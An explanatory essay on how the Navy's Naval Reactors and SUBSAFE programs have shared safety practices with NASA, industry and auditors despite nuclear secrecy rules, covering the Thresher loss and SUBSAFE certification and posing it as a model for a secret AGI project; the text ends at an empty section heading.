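# How Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE Shared Safety Lessons from Classified Programs, and What a Secret AGI Project Could Copy

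## The two Navy programs and what the law keeps secret

Two US Navy programs have much of the responsibility for keeping nuclear submarines and their crews safe. Naval Reactors (NR) is responsible for every nuclear propulsion plant in the fleet, from design to disposal. SUBSAFE, set up in 1963, certifies that a submarine can keep seawater out and recover from flooding. Both programs work under military secrecy, and NR is also subject to special US secrecy laws for nuclear technology. Even so, both have shared much of what they know about avoiding accidents with outsiders, especially the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA).

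On 9 and 13 June 2003, a NASA team held classified discussions with NR. The second volume of the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, a public progress report dated 15 July (NASA, 2003), then described at length how NR organizes itself, who must agree to a technical change, and how NR trains and audits its people. It gives a fair amount of information about how the Navy keeps reactors safe but very little about the reactors themselves. It describes the plants only in general terms: they tend to regulate themselves, have redundant equipment, and can withstand battle shock. NASA's team wrote that most of the technical requirements are classified, but still described the approach behind them as defense in depth, under which several things have to go wrong before a plant becomes unsafe.

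The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, when an O-ring seal in a solid rocket motor failed. Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, saw similarities between human space flight and submarine operations and wrote to the Secretary of the Navy in July 2002, SpaceNews reported. A joint team formed that August, and the exchange was still under way when a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003.

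A government might one day use a classified project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Such a project would have failures and near misses that other developers could learn from. It is an open question whether the Navy's way of sharing could pass on those lessons while keeping the technology secret.

### Naval Reactors

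NR dates from 4 August 1948, when the Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch in its Bureau of Ships and put Hyman G. Rickover, then a captain, in charge, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The Navy could not build reactors alone because Congress had given sole responsibility for developing atomic energy to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. *History of Naval Reactors*, by NR-HA, an association devoted to the program's past, records that Rickover also took over the Commission's Naval Reactors Branch in February 1949, which put him in charge of both halves of the program.

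The double arrangement continued after the Commission ended. The Department of Energy inherited the civilian half in the 1970s, and since 2000 that half has been part of the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, where the NR director is also a deputy administrator. On 1 February 1982, Executive Order 12344 set out the program's responsibilities, and Congress wrote them into law in 1984 and 1999; the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* lists the statutes. The statutes give NR total responsibility for naval nuclear propulsion: research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal, as well as radiological controls and the selection and training of the people who run the plants.

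A four-star admiral directs NR for an eight-year term, which NASA called the longest chartered tenure in the military. He works within the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's ship engineering organization, but also reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy on propulsion matters. In 2003, NR's headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, with another 240 at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. According to the Department of Energy, NR was operating 97 reactors at the end of 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation.

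The department also states that the program has never had a reactor accident, but this is the program's own account, and a reader without a clearance can check only parts of it. Unusually, NR both owns the reactors and controls most of the information about them. The people who decide what to release therefore understand the plant well enough to judge what a sentence would reveal, but they also have a reputation to protect.

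### SUBSAFE

SUBSAFE, which followed the loss of the submarine USS Thresher in 1963, deals with seawater hazards. In a chart of submarine hazards, NASA placed flooding, loss of depth control and the inability to recover under SUBSAFE, and reactor-plant casualties under NR. The chart listed weapons, fire, toxic materials and deep-submergence systems separately, so the two programs cover only part of submarine safety. NASA's team chose these two because the managers of the exchange thought they would compare best with human space flight.

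The programs also divide authority differently. In the Navy, a technical authority is the person or office that owns the technical requirements and must approve any departure from them. Rear Admiral Sullivan (2003) told a congressional committee that October that his office, which handled ship design and engineering, was the authority for SUBSAFE's requirements. A different office verified that shipyards had met them, whereas NR did both jobs. The programs also overlap physically, because the propulsion plant sits inside the hull that SUBSAFE certifies, and NR's engineers manage the points where the plant crosses the SUBSAFE boundary.

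NASA (2002) covered the Navy submarine program, with SUBSAFE at its center, in the first volume of the exchange, seven months before the volume on NR. That order makes sense given what each program must keep secret. SUBSAFE mostly covers the hull, piping and the records that prove their quality. Ordinary military classification can apply to all of this, but the nuclear secrecy rules apply only to the parts that involve the propulsion plant.

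### Layers of secrecy

The oldest layer is Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it covers data on atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, which includes data on submarine reactors. Such data are secret from the start, without any official having to decide so, and remain secret until the government formally declassifies them. The U.S. Navy's instruction on visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency bars even these treaty inspectors from both Restricted Data and naval nuclear propulsion spaces.

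Some classified information about naval propulsion plants is not Restricted Data. A Navy training manual that Navy Advancement reproduces has separate markings for this information and cites a classification guide that the Energy and Defense departments shared. NR therefore keeps secrets under both atomic energy law and ordinary national security classification, much as it belongs to two departments.

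Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI) includes material from both, as well as material that is not classified at all. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2010), an instruction usually cited as N9210.3, governs it. HII's *Safeguarding Unclassified Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2025), a memo from the shipbuilder to its suppliers, applies the term to information on the "design, arrangement, development, manufacture, testing, operation, administration, training, maintenance, and repair" of naval propulsion plants and their nuclear support facilities. Read literally, "administration" and "training" would cover most of what NASA printed in July 2003.

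In day-to-day use the Navy works with a narrower test, which Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) Safeguarding of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI)* (2026) reproduces from the instruction. An item is NNPI if it links three things at least once:

- a direct reference to a naval propulsion plant or support facility, for which a ship's name, a hull number or the data on a component's nameplate will do;
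- a system or component on a list in the instruction;
- details of technical parameters or operating conditions, such as design temperature or pressure.

Linking a technical detail to a particular submarine can make it NNPI. The design pressure of a listed system aboard the submarine is NNPI, but a pressure figure in an engineering textbook is not, and neither is the submarine's name. Reactor life is not NNPI either, and the Department of Energy says in its own brochure that the reactor plant of a Virginia-class attack submarine should last the ship's planned 33 years without refueling.

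For some of the listed systems, the Navy exempts commercial off-the-shelf items and small parts such as gaskets and fasteners from the test. But the NR director's office (code N00N in the instruction) can designate anything else as NNPI. The Navy also treats technology developed for uses unique to the program as closed to the public, even if it isn't NNPI, until that office decides otherwise.

Unclassified NNPI is still restricted. A contractor may send it in a single opaque envelope, where classified papers need more, but must label the computers that hold it and shred the documents before recycling them. The director's office must approve each disclosure to anyone in the executive branch who does not work for the propulsion program. A NASA engineer would need this approval today. Secure Controls Framework's text of the instruction says that a government job does not by itself justify access.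 The instruction dates from seven years after the 2003 talks, so it does not show which wording governed them.

The last two markings are For Official Use Only (FOUO) and NOFORN. FOUO was a general label for unclassified papers that an agency meant to restrict to official use, and was not specific to reactors. NOFORN bars release to foreigners. The Defense Department requires it for NNPI in the *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* entry of its current registry of controlled unclassified information. NAVSUP, the Navy's supply command, applies it in contracts to both classified and unclassified propulsion information. The Navy also enforces the bar within its own crews. *Security Limitations for Surface Nuclear Powered Ships* (2010) allows a sailor who is not a US citizen to serve as a cook on a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, but not to enter the propulsion plant or see NNPI.

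The training manual on Navy Advancement explains that unclassified material is guarded so closely because foreign intelligence services want it. The worry is reasonable, since someone who collects enough harmless-looking parameters about one ship can begin to work out how its plant performs.

### Safety practice and design information

Most of what NR gave NASA for publication was about safety practice: who decides, what they must report, and how someone else checks the result. NR mostly guards design information, which covers how the plant is built and how it performs.

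The match between practice and openness is loose, though, as a few cases show.

| Information | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree in writing to a technical change at NR | Practice | Public since 2003 (NASA) |
| Specific tools and techniques NR uses to ensure safety, and their results | Practice, with some design | Subject of classified talks in June 2003 (NASA) |
| Use of highly enriched uranium in a pressurized-water reactor | Design | Public (NR-HA) |
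| Design pressure of a listed system on a named ship | Design | NNPI (Secure Controls Framework) |
| Most of NR's technical requirements | Design, with lessons from practice | Classified (NASA) |

Design facts become public when they are general. The fact that the fuel is highly enriched explains why a small core can last for decades, but an engineer could not build one from that fact alone. Descriptions of practice can become sensitive when they are specific enough, because a detailed account of how NR tests a component also reveals what the component has to withstand.

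The last row of the table poses a problem because NR has no separate book of safety rules. It writes safety into its technical specifications and updates them as it learns. NASA reported that by 2003 the specifications included lessons from more than 5,400 reactor-years. NR's most detailed record of what has gone wrong, and of what it changed in response, is therefore largely in documents it cannot publish. NASA could describe how NR uses experience to update the specifications, but could not print the specifications themselves.

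Official definitions do not clearly separate the two kinds of information either. The DoD CUI Program's registry entry describes NNPI as information related to the safety of reactors and the control of radiation, including the setting and enforcing of standards. That wording puts safety practice at the core of the controlled category. The narrower test in N9210.3 lets NR publish some details of its practice, such as who signs a letter, because they identify no listed system and give no parameter. NR can still publish only what the director's office allows.

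The Navy's own remedy is to have authors separate the material as they write, which in effect means deciding before the first draft that part of it will be released. Navy staff may not put NNPI in a document meant for the public and must issue it in a separate supplement. Environmental and occupational safety information does not count as NNPI unless its presentation reveals something about the plant. The Navy tells authors to keep NNPI out of documents on these subjects as far as they can, because the public is more likely to obtain them. Secure Controls Framework reproduces both rules.

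This works well when the cause of a failure is human. If a submarine pump failed because an inspector skipped a check and a supervisor signed for it, the Navy could publish the whole lesson without mentioning the pump. But if the pump failed because it ran hotter than its seals could bear, the Navy would have to remove the temperature, which is the fact another engineer most needs.

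## 1953 onward: What Naval Reactors shared with industry and outside reviewers

NR was sharing technical knowledge with outsiders almost fifty years before NASA asked for any. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission assigned Rickover's group to build a civilian power station, and the electricity industry learned a great deal from it. A few outside reviewers read classified files and told the public what they concluded. NR also publishes yearly figures on radiation, waste and injuries, though outsiders can check some of these far better than others.

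### Shippingport and the handbooks

NR developed the Shippingport power station, near Pittsburgh, with the Duquesne Light Company, a utility. It started up in 1957 as the world's first full-scale nuclear plant built solely to make electricity, according to NR's own yearly report, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026). In 1974 NR began installing a new core there to test whether a water-cooled reactor could breed fuel, meaning produce more than it consumed. The test showed that it could, a first for a water-cooled plant. NR shut the station down in 1982. Another office of the Department of Energy then dismantled it, and by 1989 the site was open to any use.

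NR also regulated Shippingport throughout its construction and operation, so the program that designed the reactor decided whether it was safe, much as NR does for the fleet's reactors.

Shippingport avoided much of the secrecy problem because it was a civilian power station. Engineers could discuss its pressures and temperatures openly because those figures did not describe a naval plant.

NR's engineers and laboratories also wrote reference books that anyone could buy. Benjamin Lustman and Frank Kerze edited *The Metallurgy of Zirconium* (1955), about the metal that encases the fuel in most water-cooled reactors. Theodore Rockwell, one of Rickover's senior engineers, edited the *Reactor Shielding Design Manual* (1956). D. J. DePaul's *Corrosion and Wear Handbook for Water Cooled Reactors* followed in 1957, and Alexander Radkowsky's *Naval Reactors Physics Handbook* in 1964.

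These books explain how materials and radiation behave in general. A shielding formula works as well for a power station as for a submarine, and it does not reveal the thickness of any particular ship's shield. NR could therefore share knowledge that had cost a lot to acquire and still keep its core designs secret. But a handbook is a poor way to pass on the lesson of an accident, because an engineer can learn how fast a metal corrodes without learning which Navy component wore out early or who should have noticed.

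### Rickover's testimony and the commercial industry

After a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, Congress called Rickover to testify. His text was titled "Differences Between Naval Reactor and Commercial Nuclear Plants". NASA, which dated it to August 1979, later cited it as a summary of how NR trains people in reactor safety.

Rickover would not credit NR's success to any one practice. People often asked him how he ran the program, hoping to find something they could use themselves, and it dismayed him that they expected a simple gimmick. He told Congress that a successful program works as an integrated whole: "Each element depends on all the others." *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, given to a House committee in 2003 when Bowman was NR's director, quotes this testimony and says it describes many of the values he still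 relied on. Bowman grouped them as choosing and developing the right people, formality and discipline, technical competence, and personal responsibility.

This advice is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy only part of NR, and it is hard to test. NR had good results for a long time, but the Navy never ran a second reactor program that was identical except for one missing element, such as Rickover's personal interviews with every officer. An imitator therefore can't determine from NR's record which elements to leave out. A partial copy might still do some good, but the evidence for that has to come from the organizations that tried it.

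The naval and commercial approaches to safety also had different origins. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site where NR ran several of its prototype reactors, attributes the difference to the fact that a submarine's crew cannot escape from a reactor accident. Rickover therefore wanted to prevent accidents altogether, through faultless parts and above all through people whom NR had trained and tested. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted that its test reactors in Idaho might have accidents, so it relied on a remote location and engineered safeguards to limit the harm. It applied the same thinking when it licensed commercial plants.

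The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Bowman told the committee that NR keeps several layers of defense because "things do happen", especially at sea. Still, the contrast helps explain why the Navy's example appealed to utilities after Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident found serious faults in how the industry trained its operators, and NR put its most intensive effort into training.

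Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants and raise standards. NR's practice seems to have reached INPO mainly through people. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had been the first commander of USS Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. The utilities could learn less from documents, because they could read Rickover's testimony and the old handbooks but not the classified specifications in which NR records much of what it has learned from failures. A retired officer can teach a power station's staff to follow written procedures exactly without revealing anything about a submarine's core. INPO also limits what it makes public, sharing its evaluations of individual plants with the utilities but not publishing them.

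### Reviewers who read classified files

In August 1989 Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy and the environment, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to investigate NR's laboratories. He was responding to allegations of radiation overexposure, unsafe reactor design, and mishandled asbestos and waste, mostly at the Knolls laboratory in New York. He also wanted to know whether NR was classifying documents to avoid embarrassment.

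GAO (1991) reported on a 14-month review of two laboratories and their three prototype sites, which had nine land-based reactors, seven of them running. The review did not cover the reactors on ships.

GAO also gathered its own evidence, beyond what NR chose to show it. It sent a memorandum to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone with information to contact its Albany office in the evening or on weekends. Where someone alleged that an area was contaminated, GAO surveyed the radiation itself. Its staff also took 57 air samples in places where they thought asbestos was likely. None tested positive, but the staff found some exposed asbestos on piping and in two other places.

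GAO's nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs in detail, and the team read more than 1,700 incident reports from the prototypes. An NR contractor writes one of these reports after any departure from normal reactor operation and keeps it open until the problem is fixed. GAO read every report about certain safety systems or a possible risk to the environment, and every report since the start of 1988. It found that no significant accident, meaning one that degraded the fuel, had ever occurred.

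That threshold is high. A good incident system is meant to catch failures well before they reach the fuel, and GAO said that minor incidents had occurred. The public learned that people with access had read a large sample of the reports and found nothing grave. That is reassuring, but it gives other reactor operators little they can act on.

Before GAO published its report, NR officials checked the section on reactor safety for classified information. At Synar's request, GAO did not seek NR's official comments on the draft, though it had discussed the facts with NR officials during the audit. This process let NR keep secrets out of the report without giving it a formal opportunity to soften the findings.

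GAO found that NR had classified some documents improperly. These were no more revealing about problems than the unclassified ones, so GAO saw no sign that NR was hiding its failures. It attributed the overclassification to caution, and a chapter heading in its report called NR's practices "conservative." GAO also believed that NR's inability to release information had fed public mistrust, which suggests that secrecy can reduce trust in a program even when nobody intends to hide failures.

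An earlier inquiry also started with complaints. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the Navy's training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including claims that valves had leaked radioactive water and steam. Without the complaints, either outside review might not have happened.

NR still cites the 1991 findings. In 2000, Congress set up a compensation program for people made ill by nuclear weapons work but left out employees doing NR's work at its Energy Department sites. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson use the findings to defend that exclusion. A favorable review can therefore affect people's rights decades later, which is a good reason to ask how much the reviewers saw.

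NR has a more regular channel to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. NR does not need an NRC license, but in 1991 GAO found that NR dealt with the NRC voluntarily and had often asked it to review reactor designs and modifications. GAO's engineer read documents from both sides of this exchange: safety analysis reports, in which a designer sets out what could go wrong and how the plant would respond, and safety evaluation reports, which assess that analysis. The engineer also read NR's correspondence with the NRC, with its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, and with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the regulator.

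These reviewers can judge a design on technical details hidden from the public, but they cannot require NR to make changes. GAO wrote that NR had acted on "certain comments", so readers cannot tell how many others it declined. The public conclusions are also cautious. GAO told Congress in April 1991 that the prototypes met the intent of the safety criteria, according to the summary in GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991). Meeting the intent of a rule is a looser standard than meeting the rule, and a reader without a clearance cannot tell how much looser it was here.

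Information also flows into NR. Bowman said NR's small section for reactor safety analysis handles most of the contact with the NRC and other safety bodies, partly so that NR can adopt good practice from civilian reactors.

### The yearly public reports

NR's director signs four public reports each year, and the latest set came out in May 2026. The harbor series is the oldest. Its latest report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), lists predecessors going back to calendar year 1965.

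In 2025, by their account, naval ships and their support facilities released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity into all harbors combined. The harbor water displaced by a single submarine naturally contains more radioactivity than that. Navy staff took 1,306 sediment samples at 11 US locations that year and detected no cobalt-60, the main radioactive corrosion product from naval plants, in any of them.

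Outsiders can check these results better than anything else NR publishes. The report includes 18 charts of the monitoring locations, and a university with a dredge and a gamma detector could repeat much of the sediment work without classified information. State officials already do some monitoring. Washington's health department sampled jointly with the Puget Sound shipyard from July 2024 to July 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency has also surveyed the harbors, and its findings agreed with the Navy's, but its most recent harbor reports date from 2005.

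Even from this report, a metallurgist could infer something about the metals inside the plants, because its list of radioactive corrosion and wear products includes isotopes of hafnium, zirconium and tungsten. But the report does not link the isotopes to any ship, so an adversary could learn little from them about how a particular plant performs.

Outside rules require some disclosures. According to Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Environmental Reports and Permits*, the Knolls laboratory's water discharge permit requires it to keep five years of monitoring reports available to the public. NR cannot end such disclosures just by changing its own policy.

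Two more reports cover radiation doses. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) covers shipyards and the fleet, and the report that recounts Shippingport's history covers NR's Energy Department sites. Doses are in rem, a unit of radiation exposure. The federal limit for a worker is 5 rem a year.

| Group | Total dose, 2025 (rem) | Average per person, 2024 (rem) | Average per person, 2025 (rem) |
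|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard workers | 236 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Crews of ships and tenders, and base staff | 104 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| NR's laboratories, prototypes and Idaho facility | 25.4 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

All three averages rose in 2025. NR attributes the shipyard increase to more ships in overhaul, and the increase at its own sites to work on shutting down a prototype in New York. The combined radiation exposure for shipyards and the fleet is still about 2 percent of its 1966 peak. NR adopted the 5-rem limit in 1967, 27 years before the federal rule took effect, and reports that nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

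Outside researchers have worked with the dose records, although a reader cannot check an individual's dose. In 1978 Congress told the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to study workers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, and nine independent experts oversaw the work. NIOSH concluded in 1983 that the dose data were complete and that unreported accidents or exposures were extremely unlikely. A later Johns Hopkins University study covered 372,047 workers at eight shipyards from 1957 to 2011. It found that radiation workers died of cancer slightly less often than their unexposed colleagues.

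NR's summary of this research makes the findings look more uniform than they are. In the report on the Energy Department sites, Mueller and colleagues write that all but one of the shipyard studies found no discernible correlation between radiation and cancer deaths. A few pages earlier, they describe two NIOSH studies that found a small increase with dose. The first, from 2005, concerned leukemia at Portsmouth. The second, from 2015, pooled Portsmouth with four Energy Department sites and found a statistically significant rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. That effect was tiny and rested on few cases. The average lifetime dose of 1 rem would raise a worker's risk of dying from multiple myeloma from 0.42 to 0.44 percent. Readers can catch the discrepancy only because NR printed the details as well as the summary.

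The count of incidents is much less useful to outsiders. As performance improved, NR expanded its definition of a radiological incident to include smaller and smaller errors, so that it would keep finding problems to fix. This makes sense inside the program, but the shipyard report acknowledges that incident counts can't be used to measure performance over time because the definition has changed.

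NR offers a fixed measure instead. The Energy Department requires a formal accident investigation when someone receives an external dose of 10 rem or more, and NR says it has never had such a case. But 10 rem is twice the annual limit, so the measure would miss almost everything NR's own incident system is meant to catch. It would also miss the one injury claim ever awarded at NR's Energy Department sites. In 1955 a radioactive particle lodged for about nine days in the ear canal of a worker, who lost 65 percent of the hearing in that ear.

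A program that publishes a figure and also decides what belongs in it can leave cases out, as NR did with injury claims. In the shipyard and fleet report, Mueller and colleagues list 1,902 claims over the program's history, 73 of them successful, and add that the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified on the basis of radiation exposure. They also report that in 2020 NR discovered its data from the Department of Veterans Affairs were incomplete and added 73 missing claims, 43 of which had succeeded. In 2023 NR stopped including new radiation claims by veterans because it thought the department was granting awards without medical or scientific grounds.

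The omission is large. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128, more than the total number of awards in the table. NR may well be right about the science, since most of the lifetime doses behind those 128 awards were below 1 rem and the Department of Veterans Affairs considers factors besides radiation. But a reader who looks only at the table will misjudge how many veterans have been compensated. Readers can object only because NR discloses the exclusion and the missing numbers in a footnote.

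*Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) covers ordinary workplace injuries at NR's laboratories, its Idaho facility and its training sites. It gives a rate of 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work in 2025, compared with 2.6 for U.S. general industry in 2024. It also reports no work-related deaths at the Energy Department sites in 40 years. The comparison with general industry somewhat favors NR, because many of its employees at these sites are engineers and scientists, while general industry includes a lot of heavier work. Other Navy organizations handle non-radiological safety in the shipyards, so ordinary injuries there are not included in NR's rate.

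### The criticism that NR oversees itself

Synar asked for the 1991 review partly because he was worried about how little outside oversight NR had received. GAO confirmed that the program had been exempt from most outside oversight, although some federal and state environmental agencies had recently gained access. Worker safety is still largely exempt. The injury report describes NR as "solely responsible" for occupational safety and health at its laboratories, and NR also measures the radiation doses there, audits the controls and writes the public account.

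NR mainly replies that its internal checks are unusually strict. Its field offices carried out 919 environmental, health and safety audits of the laboratories and prototypes between January 1988 and December 1990. GAO followed up on some of them to confirm that the contractors tracked faults until they were fixed. Each site has a resident representative who reports to NR's director and has at least one assistant auditing radiation controls full-time. Radiation technicians must stop anyone working in a way that could lead to an error.

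Bowman went further and argued against relying on a separate safety department. He wanted safety to be part of every manager's job, and thought such a department would try to impose its oversight on everyone else. He still kept the small reactor safety analysis section as a last check that NR was not starting to treat threats to safety as normal. The section reports to the director, as do the managers whose work it checks.

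This is fairly strong evidence that NR catches its own mistakes. The critics also asked how anyone else would know if it stopped. As NR points out, outsiders have examined the program and agreed with it, but their reviews are getting old. The May 2026 reports rely on NIOSH's evaluation from 1983, GAO's from 1991 and the Environmental Protection Agency's last harbor surveys from 2005. The cancer studies and state sampling are more recent, but they cover radiation's effects on workers and harbors and provide little evidence about whether a reactor is close to an accident.

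GAO has since reviewed NR again. *Environmental Liabilities* (7 May 2026) examined how NR is cleaning up old facilities at sites the Energy Department owns, and judged that a disposal partnership was on track to save billions of dollars. The Senate requested that review because of the cleanup's cost, rather than the concern that had led Synar to have GAO read NR's incident reports.

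## 1963–2001: The loss of USS Thresher and the SUBSAFE program

SUBSAFE began in response to an accident the whole country knew about, whereas NR could tell outsiders that it had never had a reactor accident. USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. In June the Navy published a short explanation and kept most of the evidence secret. SUBSAFE relies on written proof that people did the work correctly. This makes its methods fairly easy to describe to outsiders, but it also leaves the Navy vulnerable when someone records a false result.

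### What the Navy thought had happened

Thresher left Kittery, Maine, on 9 April for deep-diving tests. *USS Thresher* (2023), a short history by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), describes the dive the next morning. The submarine circled slowly downward beneath a rescue ship, USS Skylark, and stopped every 100 feet so that the crew could check its systems. Near test depth, the deepest the Navy allowed it to go, the crew reported "minor difficulties" and said they were attempting to blow, or force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Skylark then received a final, unclear message that included the number 900.

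The Navy's explanation begins with the seawater pipes. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. In silver brazing, a melted silver alloy bonds the pieces without melting the pipe itself. During the submarine's last shipyard maintenance, workers tested 145 joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14 percent, or about 20, were substandard. In his 2003 testimony, Sullivan applied that rate to all 3,000 joints and estimated that more than 400 might have been substandard, which assumes that the 145 were typical.

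The shipyard did these tests on a "not-to-delay" basis, so they could not hold up the ship. Thresher went back to sea with most of its joints untested.

The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the propulsion that might have driven it to the surface. The crew could then surface only by blowing the ballast tanks, but moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the pipes, and water came in faster than they could push it out.

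A court of inquiry, the Navy's formal investigation, blamed the loss "in all probability" on flooding through an opening 2 to 5 inches wide, according to its main opinion, which the U.S. Naval Institute has printed. The court also faulted the crew's procedures for handling flooding and loss of power. It reported about a year before anyone found and photographed the crushed hull, and the U.S. Navy still says that no later evidence has settled the cause.

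The Navy could act without settling what had failed first. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a textbook on system safety, describes two of the remedies. New flood-control levers let the crew shut seawater valves from a central panel, and new high-pressure air compressors were meant to keep the emergency blow working. Both would help even in a flood that started somewhere other than a brazed joint, so fixing each step in the suspected chain protected the Navy against being wrong about the first.

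### What was published and what stayed closed

Over eight weeks, mostly in closed session, the court heard 120 witnesses and collected 255 exhibits. The Navy bound the 1,718 pages of evidence into twelve secret volumes, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* Most of the evidence was not public until a series of releases began in 2020.

The Navy told the public much less. According to the Naval Submarine League, a submariners' association, it issued two unclassified summaries in June 1963. The first, a three-page account issued on 20 June, named flooding in the engine room as the "most probable" cause.

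Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also held hearings on four days in 1963 and 1964, and published them as the 192-page *Loss of the U.S.S. "Thresher"* (1965). U.S. Congress' *Continuation of Hearings on the Navy's Investigation* (1963) carries a notice that the session was closed and that officials had deleted classified material before printing. This let the Navy tell Congress the full story and gave the public an edited transcript.

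Still, the people best able to act on the findings were already inside the Navy. The court's report contained 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations, and the Navy worked the recommendations into its requirements. It created SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, more than two weeks before the public summary.

Rickover's role is less clear. Leveson writes that he ordered his staff to design a program that would prevent another such loss. He was also the main speaker on one day of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearings. Callaghan's history thesis, *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (1987), argues that Rickover used the hearings to promote the way he managed NR, and that the disaster greatly increased his influence. But the Bureau of Ships issued SUBSAFE's rules.

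### The boundary and the evidence

The Navy issued the SUBSAFE certification criterion on 20 December 1963 and changed it 37 times over the next 11 years. In 1974 it gathered the criterion and its changes into a manual, which was still the program's basic text when Sullivan testified.

To begin certification, engineers identify every structure, system and component that keeps seawater out or helps a flooded submarine recover, and mark them on diagrams in "boundary books." These include the hull, the seawater valves and the emergency blow system. Certification covers nothing else, not even the success of the mission. Leveson thinks this narrow focus made the program's extra rigor acceptable to the people who had to work under it.

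The Navy has redrawn the boundary as submarines have become better at recovering from floods, and it had to reconsider it when computers took over steering and diving. The Virginia class, which was under construction when NASA visited in 2002, was the first to rely mainly on computer control. A Navy team wrote ten rules for the functions that software could affect. The overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

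Inside the boundary, SUBSAFE sets requirements in four areas:

- Design: the Navy approves the drawings and any departure from them, and keeps the drawings current for the life of the submarine.
- Material: the builder must install the correct material and be able to trace it. NAVSEA says the records can go back to the quarry that a metal came from.
- Fabrication: a welder must use an approved procedure and hold a formal qualification in that particular procedure. The shipyard must also calibrate its gauges and torque wrenches.
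- Testing: the builder tests components first, then systems, then the whole ship at sea. For some components it destroys samples to see how they fail.

The proof that someone met these requirements is called objective quality evidence (OQE). NASA defines it as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or words, "based on verifiable observations, measurements, or tests." A weld record or a signed pressure-test form with the reading filled in counts, but an experienced supervisor's assurance that the weld looks fine does not.

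Sullivan said that without OQE the Navy has no basis for certifying work, however well it was done, so it treats a perfect weld with no record like a bad one.

SUBSAFE also makes little use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each failure is and combines the estimates. According to Leveson, this is because such estimates usually can't be verified. Limiting their use can make it harder for engineers to decide which of two risks deserves more money, but it also keeps a shipyard from using an optimistic probability to excuse a missing test.

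### A seawater valve comes out for repair

After the Navy has certified a submarine, any work that could change something inside the boundary goes through "re-entry control." Suppose Portsmouth Naval Shipyard removes a leaking seawater valve during a long overhaul. NASA's account of the yard in 2002, together with Sullivan's testimony, suggests roughly this sequence:

1. Planners find the valve in the boundary book. They open a re-entry control record, which identifies the work and the standards it must meet, and someone with authority signs it.
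2. The workers receive written task instructions. Planners prepare these centrally, so that every public shipyard repairs the same valve on the same class of submarine in the same way.
3. The yard inspects the replacement parts on arrival and may analyze the metal. Before installing a part, a worker can check its markings against a Navy database.
4. The mechanics repair and reinstall the valve, write down what they measured and sign for it.
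5. The yard tests the valve under pressure and records the result.
6. Someone independent of the job checks that the paperwork is complete. Reviewers check the test records as well, and the yard's quality assurance office signs before the re-entry closes.

If the repaired valve doesn't meet a requirement, the manager running the overhaul needs approval from the technical authority, or from an organization that the authority has formally delegated the decision to within set limits.

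Then, before the yard floods the dry dock, its auditors examine the hull and the valves that penetrate it. Later they do "vertical" audits, picking a single item, such as our valve, and following its records all the way through. A team from NAVSEA headquarters does the same for at least three critical components and spot-checks many others. The yard cannot ask for the headquarters audit until it has finished 95 percent of its re-entry packages.

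Before sea trials, the crew runs the submarine at the pier as though it were at sea, a rehearsal called a "fast cruise." Seven parties, including the ship, the shipyard, the program manager and the safety office, must agree before it starts. After sea trials, the Navy can clear the submarine for unrestricted operations once the yard has resolved the mandatory audit findings.

The same valve would get less outside scrutiny in a shorter job. When maintenance lasts less than six months, NAVSEA headquarters does not audit the submarine. The yard and the fleet audit the work themselves, and headquarters later checks whether their process is sound. This saves time and staff, but headquarters sees many repairs only indirectly.

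### Checks between overhauls

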